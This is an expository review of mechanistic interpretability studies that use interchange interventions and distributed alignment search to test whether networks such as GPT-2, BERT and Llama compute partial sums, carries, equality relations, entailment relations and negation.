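Up to layer 4, DAS could locate x, y and z separately, so GPT-2 had apparently not started adding. By layer 11, DAS could locate only the whole sum. The change between these layers was gradual, and agreement was only partial for every variable except the whole sum.

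The whole sum scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where the three numbers were still separate. The trained model behaves like the copying network here, because a swap that carries over all three numbers produces the source's answer whether or not the network has added them yet. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this algorithm the trivial model, and conclude from its success only that 256 directions are enough to carry the inputs' effect on the output.

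Of the three partial sums, x + y agreed best with the network. Pîslar and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. Its vectors above y can contain information about x but not about z. In the middle layers, x + y and z also scored higher than the other variables, including x and y on their own. We would expect this pattern if GPT-2 had combined the first two numbers and kept the third separate, so it is reasonable evidence of a partial sum for some inputs. Chance can explain little of the agreement, because a location with no effect would match the x + y algorithm on only 6.7% of random swaps, the same rate as with digits from 0 to 9.

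### A different algorithm for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could still be a completely misleading account of the network. They consider the clique measure of 2020 and 2021 too rigid an answer, since one failed swap is enough to exclude an input.

Their alternative divides the inputs among several algorithms. As an illustration, they imagine a network that adds x and y first when x is at most 3, adds y and z first when x is from 4 to 6, and sums all three directly when x is larger. In practice, a greedy search makes the division:

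1. For each algorithm, run the swaps between all 1,000 inputs in both directions, and rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed.
2. Add inputs in that order for as long as the average success within the set stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest set to its algorithm, then repeat with the inputs that remain.
4. Give any leftovers to the trivial model.

The *strength* of the combined account is the share of inputs it does not assign to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model would give perfect agreement but zero strength.

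At layer 7 of the adding network, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms when the threshold was 90% or higher, but had no advantage at 80%. The difference was clearer in a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another covered 88%.

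Some of this gain is guaranteed because the search starts with the largest set of inputs that any single algorithm can cover and can only add to it. A combination therefore never does worse than its best member. The search also measures agreement separately within each set, so it doesn't test swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms. A combined account could score 100% without describing what happens when half of the network's state comes from an input in another set.

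Strength doesn't measure how much adding the network has done, either. An input assigned to the variable x counts towards strength, even though x is just one of the original numbers. In the copying network, x + y alone would reach full strength with perfect agreement.

### Partial sums in larger language models

Llama-3-8B answers 99.4% of three-number additions (A + B + C) correctly without writing out any steps. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the model's computation to find out where it adds. For roughly the first half of the layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The average for B still identifies B, but it can't contain A + B, because A varied. After those layers, they let only the last token receive information from the others, and only for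 two layers.

This restricted model still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Mamidanna and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that Llama computes A + B at the token for B and adds C later. The result does show that Llama can add the numbers without that step. But the last token receives all three numbers with about 15 layers left to add them, and the experiment doesn't test whether Llama adds two of them first in those layers.

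*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) reports a real case of the copying problem in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt defines b as the sum or difference of two digits and asks for the sum or difference of b and another number, k. Suppose the base has b = 4 + 3 and k = 1, and the source has b = 4 + 1 and k = 3. Both answers are 8. If the model uses b, replacing the base's b with the source's should change the base's answer to 5 + 1 = 6, which isn't the answer to either prompt.

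Replacing the whole vector at the end of b's equation gave the predicted answer in 87% of 1,000 pairs, but most of this apparent effect of b came from a copy of one of its inputs. The last token of the equation is the second digit, and replacing only the directions that encode this digit gave the predicted answer in 88% of pairs. Replacing the directions for b, after removing any overlap with the copied digits, gave it in 4%.

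Merin also replaced the vectors at all five positions between the equation and the token before the answer, at every layer. The predicted answer appeared in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with about 90% when Merin replaced the vectors above the digit that differed. Qwen evidently doesn't pass b along those positions as a separate value. These swaps can't rule out that it computes b just before answering.

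In another model, Ouro-1.4B, Merin did find signs of a partial sum that the model never writes. The prompts were word problems with the answer a + b − c, such as one about a girl who has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. Just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer, a probe could read the last digit of a + b more accurately than it could have if the model had stored only separate copies of the inputs. The signal also changed appropriately when the problem called for a − b instead.

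Swapping the partial sum a + b had little effect on Ouro's answer. Ouro runs its layers up to four times. Swapping the directions for a + b after the third pass gave the predicted digit in 1.7% of pairs, and swapping them after each of the first three passes gave it in about 4%. The same swaps with the directions for the answer gave the predicted digit in 90% and 91% of pairs, respectively. Merin considers it unresolved whether Ouro uses the sum, because the signal is weak and a + b can't be distinguished from the finished answer with c added back.

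### The search for a carry

In two-digit addition, the natural intermediate variable is the carry. To compute 17 + 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1 to the tens. If we replace that carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm's answer changes from 42 to 32. Geiger uses this example to teach interchange interventions in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

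Researchers had little success finding the carry in real language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, using problems the models could solve. They looked in the layers above the last tokens of the prompt and of the second number. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

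| What the swap replaces | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Directions learned by DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

Half of the base and source pairs were random, and the other half always required the answer to change. Intervening on a location with no effect would give the right answer on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, for a score of about 25%. Gemma's results are not far above that, and Mueller and colleagues describe them as at chance.

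Llama's results look better, but a location can pass on some of the pairs without holding the carry. In one pair, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the base changes its answer from 92 to 82, which is also the source's answer, so a location that held only the final answer would pass. If all the pairs in that half of the test are like this one, copying the answer would score about 50% overall, and Llama's best score of 65% is less impressive than it seems. Mueller and colleagues see "only faint signs of success" in Llama's results, and think it probably did better than Gemma because it reads a multi-digit number as a single token.

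They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that swaps along linear directions can't isolate. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team in a follow-up competition improved on the benchmark's methods for locating variables by using non-linear transformations.

A stricter test had even less success. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B on longer additions, using pairs of problems in which only one carries into a chosen column. Dalton picked the problems so that changing the carry should change only that column's digit. For example, if the column adds 3 + 4, an incoming carry would change its digit from 7 to 8 without affecting the next column. A swap counted as a success only if the whole answer was as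 predicted, so a location where the swap had no effect would score zero.

Probes decoded the carries well, but swaps rarely changed the answer as predicted. On 64 new pairs, Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer once (1.6%) in the version of Olmo trained with supervised fine-tuning, and eight times (12.5%) in the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Replacing whole vectors for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation never produced it. Dalton notes that Olmo may spread the carry over many locations or encode it non-linearly, that the search may have missed it, or that Olmo may not add with carries in the way the algorithm assumes.

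## Do networks compare two pairs by first judging each pair?

The evidence for partial sums and carries in trained networks is mixed. The Stanford group got a much clearer result from a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is true when

(w = x) = (y = z).

The answer is true if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, stores the two results as intermediate variables, and compares them. But a network could give the same answers while keeping the four objects separate until the last step.

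### A task from animal psychology

The psychologist David Premack used this kind of task in 1983 and suggested that it might require a form of symbolic abstraction that only language makes possible. In one version for animals, the subject sees AA and must match it to BB, a new pair of identical objects. Geiger and colleagues recount in their 2020 paper on equality that great apes succeeded only with extensive language experience or special training. In a 1997 experiment, only the chimpanzees that had first learned to judge single pairs passed. Judging a single pair seems much easier, since even bees can learn it from a few trials.

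Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubted that neural networks could learn even the simple version. In 1999 and 2001, he and his colleagues reported that certain networks could not apply the equality relation to items absent from training. They concluded that a network needs a built-in symbolic operation for equality. If that were true of all networks, there would be little point in searching an ordinary network for a general variable meaning "same".

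### Why new objects defeated earlier networks

Geiger and colleagues accept Marcus's results but blame the way the networks received their inputs. Suppose every object has its own input unit, which is 1 when the object is present and 0 otherwise. After an error, training changes the weight from input unit i to hidden unit j in proportion to

xᵢ × δⱼ,

where xᵢ is the value of the input unit and δⱼ measures how the hidden unit affected the error. If an object never appears in training, its xᵢ is always 0, so its weights keep their random starting values. When the object finally appears in a test, those random weights help determine the answer. Giving each property its own on-off unit causes the same trouble. A network that has never seen a circle has untrained weights for "circle".

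The group instead represented each object by a list of random numbers. Every object then uses all the input units, so a new object passes through weights that training has already made useful. This allowed a strict test using only objects that had not appeared in training. An ordinary network with one hidden layer learned to judge single pairs of new objects almost perfectly, though it needed more than 1,000 examples.

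An equality network can't be right about every possible pair of objects. Geiger and colleagues prove that if it scores "same" above "different" for a pair of identical objects, it must also do so for some pairs that differ very slightly, because its scores change continuously with its inputs. In practice, the network tests whether two objects are close enough to count as the same.

Another experiment used sequences of the form ABA, which Marcus and colleagues had used to test infants. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, learned to produce the pattern with new objects. It trained only on correct sequences, but it needed tens of thousands of them.

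### From one pair to two

The 2020 study then tested networks on hierarchical equality, again with new objects. The table gives the approximate number of training examples each network needed to do well.

| Task | Network | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | One hidden layer | Over 1,000 |
| Two pairs | One hidden layer | Nearly 100,000 |
| Two pairs | Two hidden layers | Over 20,000 |
| Two pairs | One-pair network, used three times | Under 2,000, after training on single pairs |

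With two hidden layers, training the objects' vectors beforehand to encode some arbitrary properties reduced the requirement to a little over 10,000 examples.

The experiment in the last row resembles the one with the chimpanzees. The researchers trained a network on single pairs, then applied it to each of two pairs, and then to the two hidden vectors it had produced. It scored above chance even before any training on comparing two pairs.

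That transfer is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always answered "false" would score 50% on the test. The test had equal numbers of four kinds of input: both pairs "same", both pairs "different", and the two mixed cases. The correct answer is false only for the mixed cases. With little or no further training, the network did well on those and badly on the others, which is the same pattern that always answering "false" would produce.

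The errors probably arise because the network learned to judge single pairs by detecting matching vectors. Two "different" pairs, (A, B) and (C, D), will usually produce hidden vectors that don't match, so the network outputs "different" even though both pairs stand in the same relation. This explanation fits the fact that two "different" pairs remained the hardest case even after further training.

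Better transfer still wouldn't show whether networks judge each pair first when they aren't built to. The researchers connected the three copies by hand, and they acknowledge that this assumes the hierarchy instead of having the network learn it from data.

The network with two hidden layers had no such wiring, but the study tested only the networks' answers and did not intervene on their internal states. Geiger and colleagues were therefore cautious about the single-pair result, writing that the networks had learned equality "or at least how to simulate that relation".

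### A network built to judge each pair

The 2025 *Causal Abstraction* paper includes a network whose weights the researchers chose by hand so that it would follow the obvious algorithm. Each object is a pair of numbers:

- pentagon = (0.012, −0.301)
- square = (−0.812, 0.456)
- triangle = (0.682, 0.333)

The first layer has eight units, four for each pair of objects. For objects a and b, the four units hold the positive part of a − b and the positive part of b − a, for each of the two numbers. Adding the four units gives the total difference between the objects, which is zero only if they are identical. Call this total D₁ for the first pair and D₂ for the second. The later layers then compute

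score for "false" = |D₁ − D₂| − 0.999999 × (D₁ + D₂).

The score for "true" is always 10⁻¹⁴, and the network gives the answer with the higher score. If both pairs are identical, the score for "false" is exactly zero, so the answer is "true". If only one pair is identical, the score for "false" is a millionth of the other pair's difference, which is still large enough to make the answer "false". If neither pair is identical, the score for "false" is negative (unless one difference is around a million times smaller than the other), so the answer is "true".

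These scores come from Geiger's tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*. The formula in the *Causal Abstraction* paper assigns the first score to "true", which would reverse every answer.

The algorithm's two variables match the two groups of four units. In the paper's example, the base has two pentagons, then a triangle and a square, and the source has a square and a pentagon, then two triangles. The table also shows a second swap for comparison.

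| Run | D₁ | D₂ | Score for "false" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1.617 | 0.0000016 | False |
| Source | 1.581 | 0 | 0.0000016 | False |
| Base with the source's second pair of objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
| Base with the source's first pair of objects | 1.581 | 1.617 | −3.162 | True |

In the paper's example, shown in the third row, the experimenter replaces the values of the four units for the base's second pair with their values from the source run. The matching change in the algorithm replaces "different" with "same", so both pairs now count as "same" and the answer becomes true. The network also outputs true. The answer is false for both the base and the source on their own, so a location that had no effect or just copied the source's answer would fail this test.

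Geiger's tutorial runs 2,048 randomly generated swaps on the network, and all of them give the predicted answer. This is because, by the formula, the output for objects like these depends only on whether D₁ and D₂ are zero.

The four units hold 1.494, 0, 0 and 0.123 for the triangle and square, and would hold other values for another pair of unequal objects, so they do not hold a plain "same" or "different". Under the alignment, all of these states count as "different" because the later layers treat them alike.

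### Both relations in the first layer of a trained network

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of a layer and swaps variables in the rotated layer, to networks that had learned the task from examples. The networks had three hidden layers of either 16 or 32 units each. After training on 1.92 million examples, they answered every test question correctly, including questions about new objects.

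The researchers searched each layer for the two relations, using a separate set of directions for each. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The two labels were equally common, so a network that gave the same answer every time would score 0.50.

| Units per layer | Directions per relation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
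| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The relations are in the first layer, but by the third layer DAS can no longer find them. We would expect this order if the network first judged each pair and then compared the results. Once it has combined the two relations into an answer, neither can be replaced on its own. But the low scores in layer 3 don't show directly that the network has discarded the relations, since DAS might have missed them or they might no longer lie along separate directions.

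The rotation matters here, because the best block of neighbouring neurons scored only 0.60. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical account, uses this network to argue that we must sometimes translate a network's state into new coordinates before grouping states into the values of a variable. For the smaller network, a stronger version of that claim would have been easy to check by testing all 12,870 ways to assign eight of the 16 neurons to the first relation and the rest to the second. At about a second each, this would have taken three and a half hours.

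### Does the first layer still hold the objects?

A score of 1.00 is not enough to show that the first layer judges each pair. In the 16-unit network, each object is a list of four numbers, so a pair takes up eight. The network got its perfect score when each relation had eight directions, exactly enough to hold both objects. If the first layer only copied its input, swapping those eight directions would move a whole pair from the source to the base, and the later layers could then compare the two objects. The addition network that copies its inputs passes the test for the same reason.

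Two results count against this explanation. The first is that swapping a single direction per relation succeeded 88% of the time, and using two directions raised this to 97%. A single direction carries one number, which can't generally preserve two objects of four numbers each, so the later layers evidently need only a small summary of each pair.

The other is a test that Geiger and colleagues designed for this purpose. They fixed the directions that DAS had found for the first relation and learned a second rotation within them, this time using half of the directions to look for the identity of the first object.

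Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), which is false, and the source's first object is B. If the network stores its first object separately, replacing A with B should make the first pair identical and change the answer to true. In the 16-unit network, when the relation had eight directions, the second search had four, exactly the number needed to represent one object. This search could have succeeded completely if the first layer had copied its input, but it scored 0.51. The other settings all scored 0.50 or 0.51. A direct search of the whole first layer for the object's identity scored at most 0.52. The same kind of test on BERT gave nearly the opposite result for word relations.

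Geiger and colleagues conclude that the relations are "entirely abstracted from the entities participating in the relation" and that the network truly implements the symbolic algorithm. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the first layer does not seem to keep the first object in a form that a rotation can separate, and that the later layers use what it does keep to tell "same" from "different". The published test covers only the first of the four objects, although we expect similar results for the others by symmetry.

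The test also can't distinguish a true-or-false value from a measure of how much two objects differ. The hand-built network would fail the identity test too, because its first layer keeps only the differences between a and b, so nobody could replace a while leaving b in place. But those differences vary from one unequal pair to another. The sum of the four units for a pair is a single direction that gives the total difference, and swapping that one number would be enough to pass every test of the relation.

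The trained network may well do something similar. Its first layer can only take weighted sums of the inputs and set negative results to zero, so it is suited to measuring differences but not to sharply classifying pairs as same or different. Researchers could check by comparing the states for pairs that differ a little with those for pairs that differ a lot. If the states vary with the size of the difference, "judging each pair" would mean measuring how far apart its objects are, and the later layers would determine what counts as the same.

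### How secure is the result?

The scores in the table, like the BERT scores, are the best of three runs on the training data. Inflation is less of a concern here because a rotation could hardly have memorised the 640,000 examples DAS learned from. A rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable parameters, and one of 32 dimensions has 496.

A bigger concern is that DAS may miss alignments that exist. In the 16-unit network, it reached 1.00 when it searched for both relations with eight directions each, but only 0.90 when it searched for the first relation alone with eight directions. If both figures describe the same network, the directions that worked for the first relation in the joint search would also work in the single search, which could then have scored close to 1.00. The best of three runs was about ten points lower. This makes the 0.51 for the first object's identity weaker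 evidence that no alignment exists, though a search would have to miss by much more than ten points to score at chance when a perfect alignment existed.

The study also covers a narrow range of networks. In each setting, the researchers ran the search three times on the same frozen network, so the runs test whether the search is reliable, not whether another network would learn the same solution. Networks of both sizes had the same simple design and received objects as ready-made vectors, so the same object always produced exactly the same numbers, whereas an animal or a vision system may have to recognise one object in two different images.

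Geiger's tutorial repeats part of the work on a newly trained network with 16 units per layer. The network learned from about a million examples and was almost perfect on 10,000 questions about objects it had not seen. According to Geiger and colleagues, the tutorial also reproduces the DAS result. This is evidence that the finding did not depend on one set of weights, but it comes from the same group.

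Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment independently in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The first layer's advantage disappeared when they replaced the rotation with more complex, non-linear maps. The contrast between layers 1 and 3 therefore shows where a rotation can separate the two relations, but not where the network loses the information needed to recover them.

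## Does BERT store the entailment relation or only the two words?

When Geiger and colleagues applied their identity test to BERT in 2023, they could replace a single word inside what had looked like a stored relation between two words. This raises the question of whether their 2020 result was evidence, as they had thought, that BERT uses lexrel, the variable that represents which of two words is broader.

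BERT might compute that *pugs* is narrower than *dogs* in an early layer and pass only that relation to later layers, or it might pass on both words for later layers to compare. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues favoured the first account, arguing that a network can handle new words under "not" only if it reverses the relation in general, so that "the identity of the substituted words must be abstracted away".

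### Why the 2020 swaps fit both accounts

Suppose the base example has "not", with *trees* in the premise and *elms* in the hypothesis, so its label is "entailment". The source has *pugs* in the premise and *dogs* in the hypothesis. The experimenter replaces the layer-3 vector above *elms* with the one above *dogs*. For this swap, INFER, the short program the group compared with BERT, predicts "neutral". The table shows what would happen depending on what information the inserted vector held.

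| Content of the vector above *dogs* | What the later layers do | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The premise has the narrower word" | Reverse this relation because of "not" | Neutral |
| Both *pugs* and *dogs* | Compare the two words, then reverse the result | Neutral |
| Only *dogs* | Compare *trees* with *dogs*, which are unrelated | Neutral |

The second row is possible because, by layer 3, the vector above *dogs* could easily contain information about *pugs* as well.

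The third row gets the right label only by chance. Unrelated words would always give "neutral", but INFER often predicts "entailment", so some other swaps would give the wrong label. A clique of three or more such examples could contain only one of the two word relations, and the clique of 98 contained both. The 2020 swaps are therefore evidence against the third account, but they can't distinguish between the first two. The probes can't either, because a probe could learn to compute the relation from a vector that stores only the two words.

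### A perfect score at layer 9

In the 2023 study, Geiger and colleagues used a different BERT, one already fine-tuned on MNLI, and trained it on MoNLI until it labelled every training and test example correctly. They then applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions of a vector to swap, to the CLS vector at three layers. The table gives the range of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with 64, 128 and 256 directions per variable.

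| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation | 0.65–0.67 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Word relation only | 0.88–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.88–0.89 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.88–0.93 |

The algorithm in the first row allows a more demanding swap than the 2020 study did. In the example with *trees* and *elms*, taking only the negation variable from a source without "not" should change "entailment" to "neutral", and so should taking only the relation from *pugs* and *dogs*. Taking both should leave the label as "entailment", because the two changes cancel out. With 256 directions for each variable at layer 9, BERT gave the predicted label every time.

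The layer 9 scores are better evidence than the 2020 clique that BERT reverses the relation under "not". They are far higher than copying would produce, since a location that just copied the source's answer would agree with INFER on only about half of random swaps. Even the lowest score in the later replication, 0.87, is much too high for copying.

### The second rotation

Even with a perfect score for the relation, those directions could hold either the relation or the two words. To find out which, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation within those directions, as they had for the equality network. This time they tried to match the answers of an algorithm that replaces one word.

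Suppose the base has *dogs* in the premise, *pugs* in the hypothesis and no negation, so its label is "neutral". If the source's hypothesis has *animals*, the algorithm replaces *pugs* with *animals*, compares *dogs* with *animals* and outputs "entailment".

The second search could find a separate word to replace only if the directions held more than the relation. It reached an IIA of 0.97 with 32 and 64 directions and 0.98 with 128, whereas the same kind of search had scored about 0.50 in the equality network. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the apparent relation in BERT was "in fact a 'data structure' of two word identity representations".

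The published scores cover only one of the two words. According to the main text, it is the premise's word, but the appendix describes replacing the hypothesis's word. In either case, that the data structure also contains the other word is an inference.

### Could a stored relation pass the identity test?

A more serious problem is that, with the source examples the group used, replacing the word and replacing the relation may lead to the same answer. Most random pairs of words, such as *car* and *tree*, have no clear entailment label, so the group chose a new word that was broader or narrower than the base's premise word and built the source sentences around it.

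The table shows two possible sources for the base with *dogs* in the premise and *pugs* in the hypothesis.

| Source's premise and hypothesis words | Answer if the swap replaces the word | Answer if the swap replaces the relation |
|---|---|---|
| *cats*, *animals* | Entailment (*dogs* and *animals*) | Entailment (narrower, then broader) |
| *animals*, *mammals* | Entailment (*dogs* and *mammals*) | Neutral (broader, then narrower) |

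With the first source, BERT would pass the identity test even if it had stored only the relation. The second source distinguishes the two accounts because both it and the base are "neutral" on their own, so BERT should output "entailment" only if the swap replaces the word.

Geiger and colleagues don't report how many of their sources were of the second kind. If there were few, a score of 0.97 would fit either account. At layer 9, the direct search for a word's identity scored 0.93 to 0.96, while the search for the relation scored 1.00. This gap of a few points might mean that the two tests often had different correct answers, but it could also be search error, because the direct search evidently missed better alignments. With 128 directions it scored 0.93, although the second rotation found 128 directions within the same vector that scored 0.98.

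The data structure is a plausible interpretation, but the test as described doesn't establish it. Repeating the search with only the second kind of source would be a simple way to answer the question for this network.

### How far does this revise the 2020 claim?

Even if the 2023 BERT stores the two words, the 2020 BERT may not have, because the two networks were trained differently. The researchers kept the test words out of the 2020 network's negated training examples, so it had to apply "not" to new words. The 2023 network may not have had to do this. Geiger and colleagues write that they sampled 10,000 examples from MoNLI, which has only 2,678. If they sampled with replacement, the sample would have included about 98% of the dataset, and BERT could have learned the right label for nearly every pair of words individually, in which case storing the two words would have been enough.

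Alternatively, the group may have made extra examples by putting MoNLI's words into new sentences, as it did for the identity test. The paper doesn't explain the number or how the test examples differed from the training ones. BERT's perfect test score is therefore weaker evidence of a general rule than the 2020 score of 90.0%.

The studies also examined different layers of two different networks. If a single network had formed the relation by layer 3, finding both words in its CLS vector at layer 9 would be a little surprising, though the network could keep the words as well as the relation. Because the networks differ, we can't infer from the later finding what the earlier vector held. The 2020 method couldn't reveal this either, since it moved all 768 numbers at once, including any trace of the words.

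The scores come from the training data, so memorisation could have inflated them. Any inflation is probably smaller for the second rotation than for the first, because a rotation within 64 directions has only 2,016 adjustable parameters and the group trained it on 10,000 swaps.

The re-analysis does not change the results of the successful 2020 swaps, but it undermines the argument that BERT must have discarded the words. A network can keep two words until a late layer, compare them there by a general rule, and still handle new words correctly. Success on held-out words therefore shows that the comparison generalises, but not which layer performs it.

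### Is a store of two words still lexrel?

One can reasonably argue that BERT does store the relation. INFER begins by getting the relation between the two words, but doesn't specify how. Causal abstraction allows many states of a network to count as the same value of a variable. The states for *pugs* and *dogs* and for *cats* and *animals* could both count as "narrower, then broader", provided that the later layers treat them alike. On this view, BERT encodes lexrel by storing the two words.

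The argument that BERT stores only the two words starts from the order of steps in INFER, which computes the relation before determining whether to reverse it. A network that holds two separate words hasn't yet computed the relation, just as the addition network that copies its inputs hasn't computed a partial sum. Geiger and colleagues seem to have had this distinction in mind in 2023, when they wrote that the equality network "truly implements" its algorithm but called BERT's version a data structure.

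If we only want to predict how the later layers will respond to a change of relation, we can treat BERT as storing the entailment relation. But the answer that it stores only the two words is better if we want to know what BERT has computed by layer 9. A more detailed algorithm could serve both purposes by storing the two words, comparing them, and then reversing the result if necessary.

The layer scores are weak evidence for such a sequence. With 256 directions, the score for the relation stays at 1.00 from layer 9 to layer 11, while the score for a word's identity falls from 0.96 to 0.88. We would expect this if BERT compared the words between those layers, although the fall isn't much larger than the errors of the search. The published second rotation covers only layer 9, so a natural next step would be to run it at layer 11.

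### Independent tests of word relations and contexts

A group that included Julia Rozanova, Marco Valentino and André Freitas studied the two pieces of information that INFER needs, the relation between the words and whether the context reverses it. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) cites the 2020 swaps as evidence that NLI models represent word relations quite well and use them. In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (2021), Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues used probes to look for information about monotonicity, the property of the context that determines whether the relation is reversed. They found little in popular models with high benchmark scores, and more in models that had received targeted training.

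Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, changed the text instead of the internal states. For example, "There's a cat on the pc" entails "There's a cat on the machine". Replacing *pc* with *tree* and *machine* with *fruit tree* removes the entailment, so a model should change its answer. Other replacements keep the relation the same and shouldn't affect the answer. The table gives the share of answers that changed in each case.

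| Network and training data | Answer should change (%) | Answer should stay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and then HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 |

HELP is a training set designed for inferences of this kind. RoBERTa clearly responds to word relations, and more so after training on HELP. BERT's row is weak evidence against the 2020 study, because this BERT scored only 76.6% on SNLI with two labels, while the 2020 one scored 90.8% with three. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, warns that ready-made models number their labels differently and that mistakes are possible, which might explain the low score.

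When the researchers changed the context but kept the words, the models trained only on large benchmarks usually didn't change their answers as they should have. The earlier version suggests that such models label a pair by its word relation regardless of context, as BERT did in 2020 before it was trained on negated examples. Training on HELP made RoBERTa much more sensitive to context, but its accuracy on two-label MNLI fell from 94.1% to 66.8%.

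Removing information from the internal states was less informative. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues trained a linear probe to read a feature from the final CLS vector, erased the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than guessing. Erasing the word relation from RoBERTa changed its accuracy on the task by only 0.06 percentage points. Erasing both the relation and the monotonicity changed it by 0.32 points, even though the correct labels depend only on these two features.

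RoBERTa may still have used one or both features, because the erasure method evidently left enough information behind for the classifier to work with. Erasing the correct answer in the same way lowered performance by only 1.57 points, even though the network could hardly have done without it.

The researchers then did the reverse and kept only the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the word relation, but directions for monotonicity raised it little faster than random ones did. Part of this difference is expected because the data included unrelated words, which never give an entailment, so the relation can rule out an answer without monotonicity, but not the other way round. The final CLS vector is also a late point to test, because BERT-like models have normally computed the answer by then.

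The evidence that language models track monotonicity is better outside NLI. Words like "any" fit in downward contexts ("She didn't buy any flowers") but not in most upward ones. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that models use a general notion of monotonicity to predict where such words can occur. A model may therefore learn about monotonicity in pre-training and still not apply it when judging entailment.

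### Negation since ScoNe

Training data can also close this gap. After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa scored only 8.9% on double negation. When She et al. added training examples from ScoNe, it scored 100% in all six conditions, including double negation, on words absent from that training data.

Two proposed programs would each solve the whole test. One stores a separate true-or-false value for each negation, and the other counts the negations that apply to the word. Both reverse the relation if exactly one negation applies. They give the same answers but use different intermediate variables, so interchange interventions could help determine which one a successful network resembles.

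Larger language models could attempt the test without training on NLI, but they made familiar mistakes. With the best prompt, InstructGPT got 82% right overall, while a program that ignores negation got 66%. On examples where one negation applied to the word and another did not, InstructGPT got only 43%. It did much better at finishing short stories whose sense depended on a negation, with over 90% of its endings judged coherent, so the format of the task evidently mattered a great deal.

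Recent models still have trouble with some simple negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers that were correct without "not" were repeated when it was added. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Models repeated an original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

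Yoon and colleagues also adapted DAS to separate information about the type of answer, such as a city, from the preference for one candidate over another in the open models. Negation mostly left the answer type unchanged but changed the preference, weakening "Madrid" and strengthening a favourite alternative. This process fails if the original answer has too much support or is itself the favourite.

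In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models scored the right answer above the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with more than 91% of prompts without negation. Yet adding the negation raised the right answer's score relative to the wrong one's in at least 95% of cases. Blocking attention in the later layers raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%, so some of the errors arose because these layers counteracted a correct earlier step.

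That earlier step resembles the choice between storing a relation and storing only the two words. A model could keep "not" and "gas" separate until the end, or combine them early into something like "solid or liquid". Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B mainly combine them early. The models bring "not" to the position of the negated word, and their middle layers then produce a representation that favours the alternatives. They also suppress the negated word directly, but to a lesser extent.

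The strongest models can precisely follow rules for negation when a problem states them. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) turned logic programs into ordinary English and specified one of four ways to interpret "not". Two frontier models got everything right on the main test set, while the best open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the interpretation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models' accuracy differed dramatically when the same negation was written as a prefix instead of the word "not".

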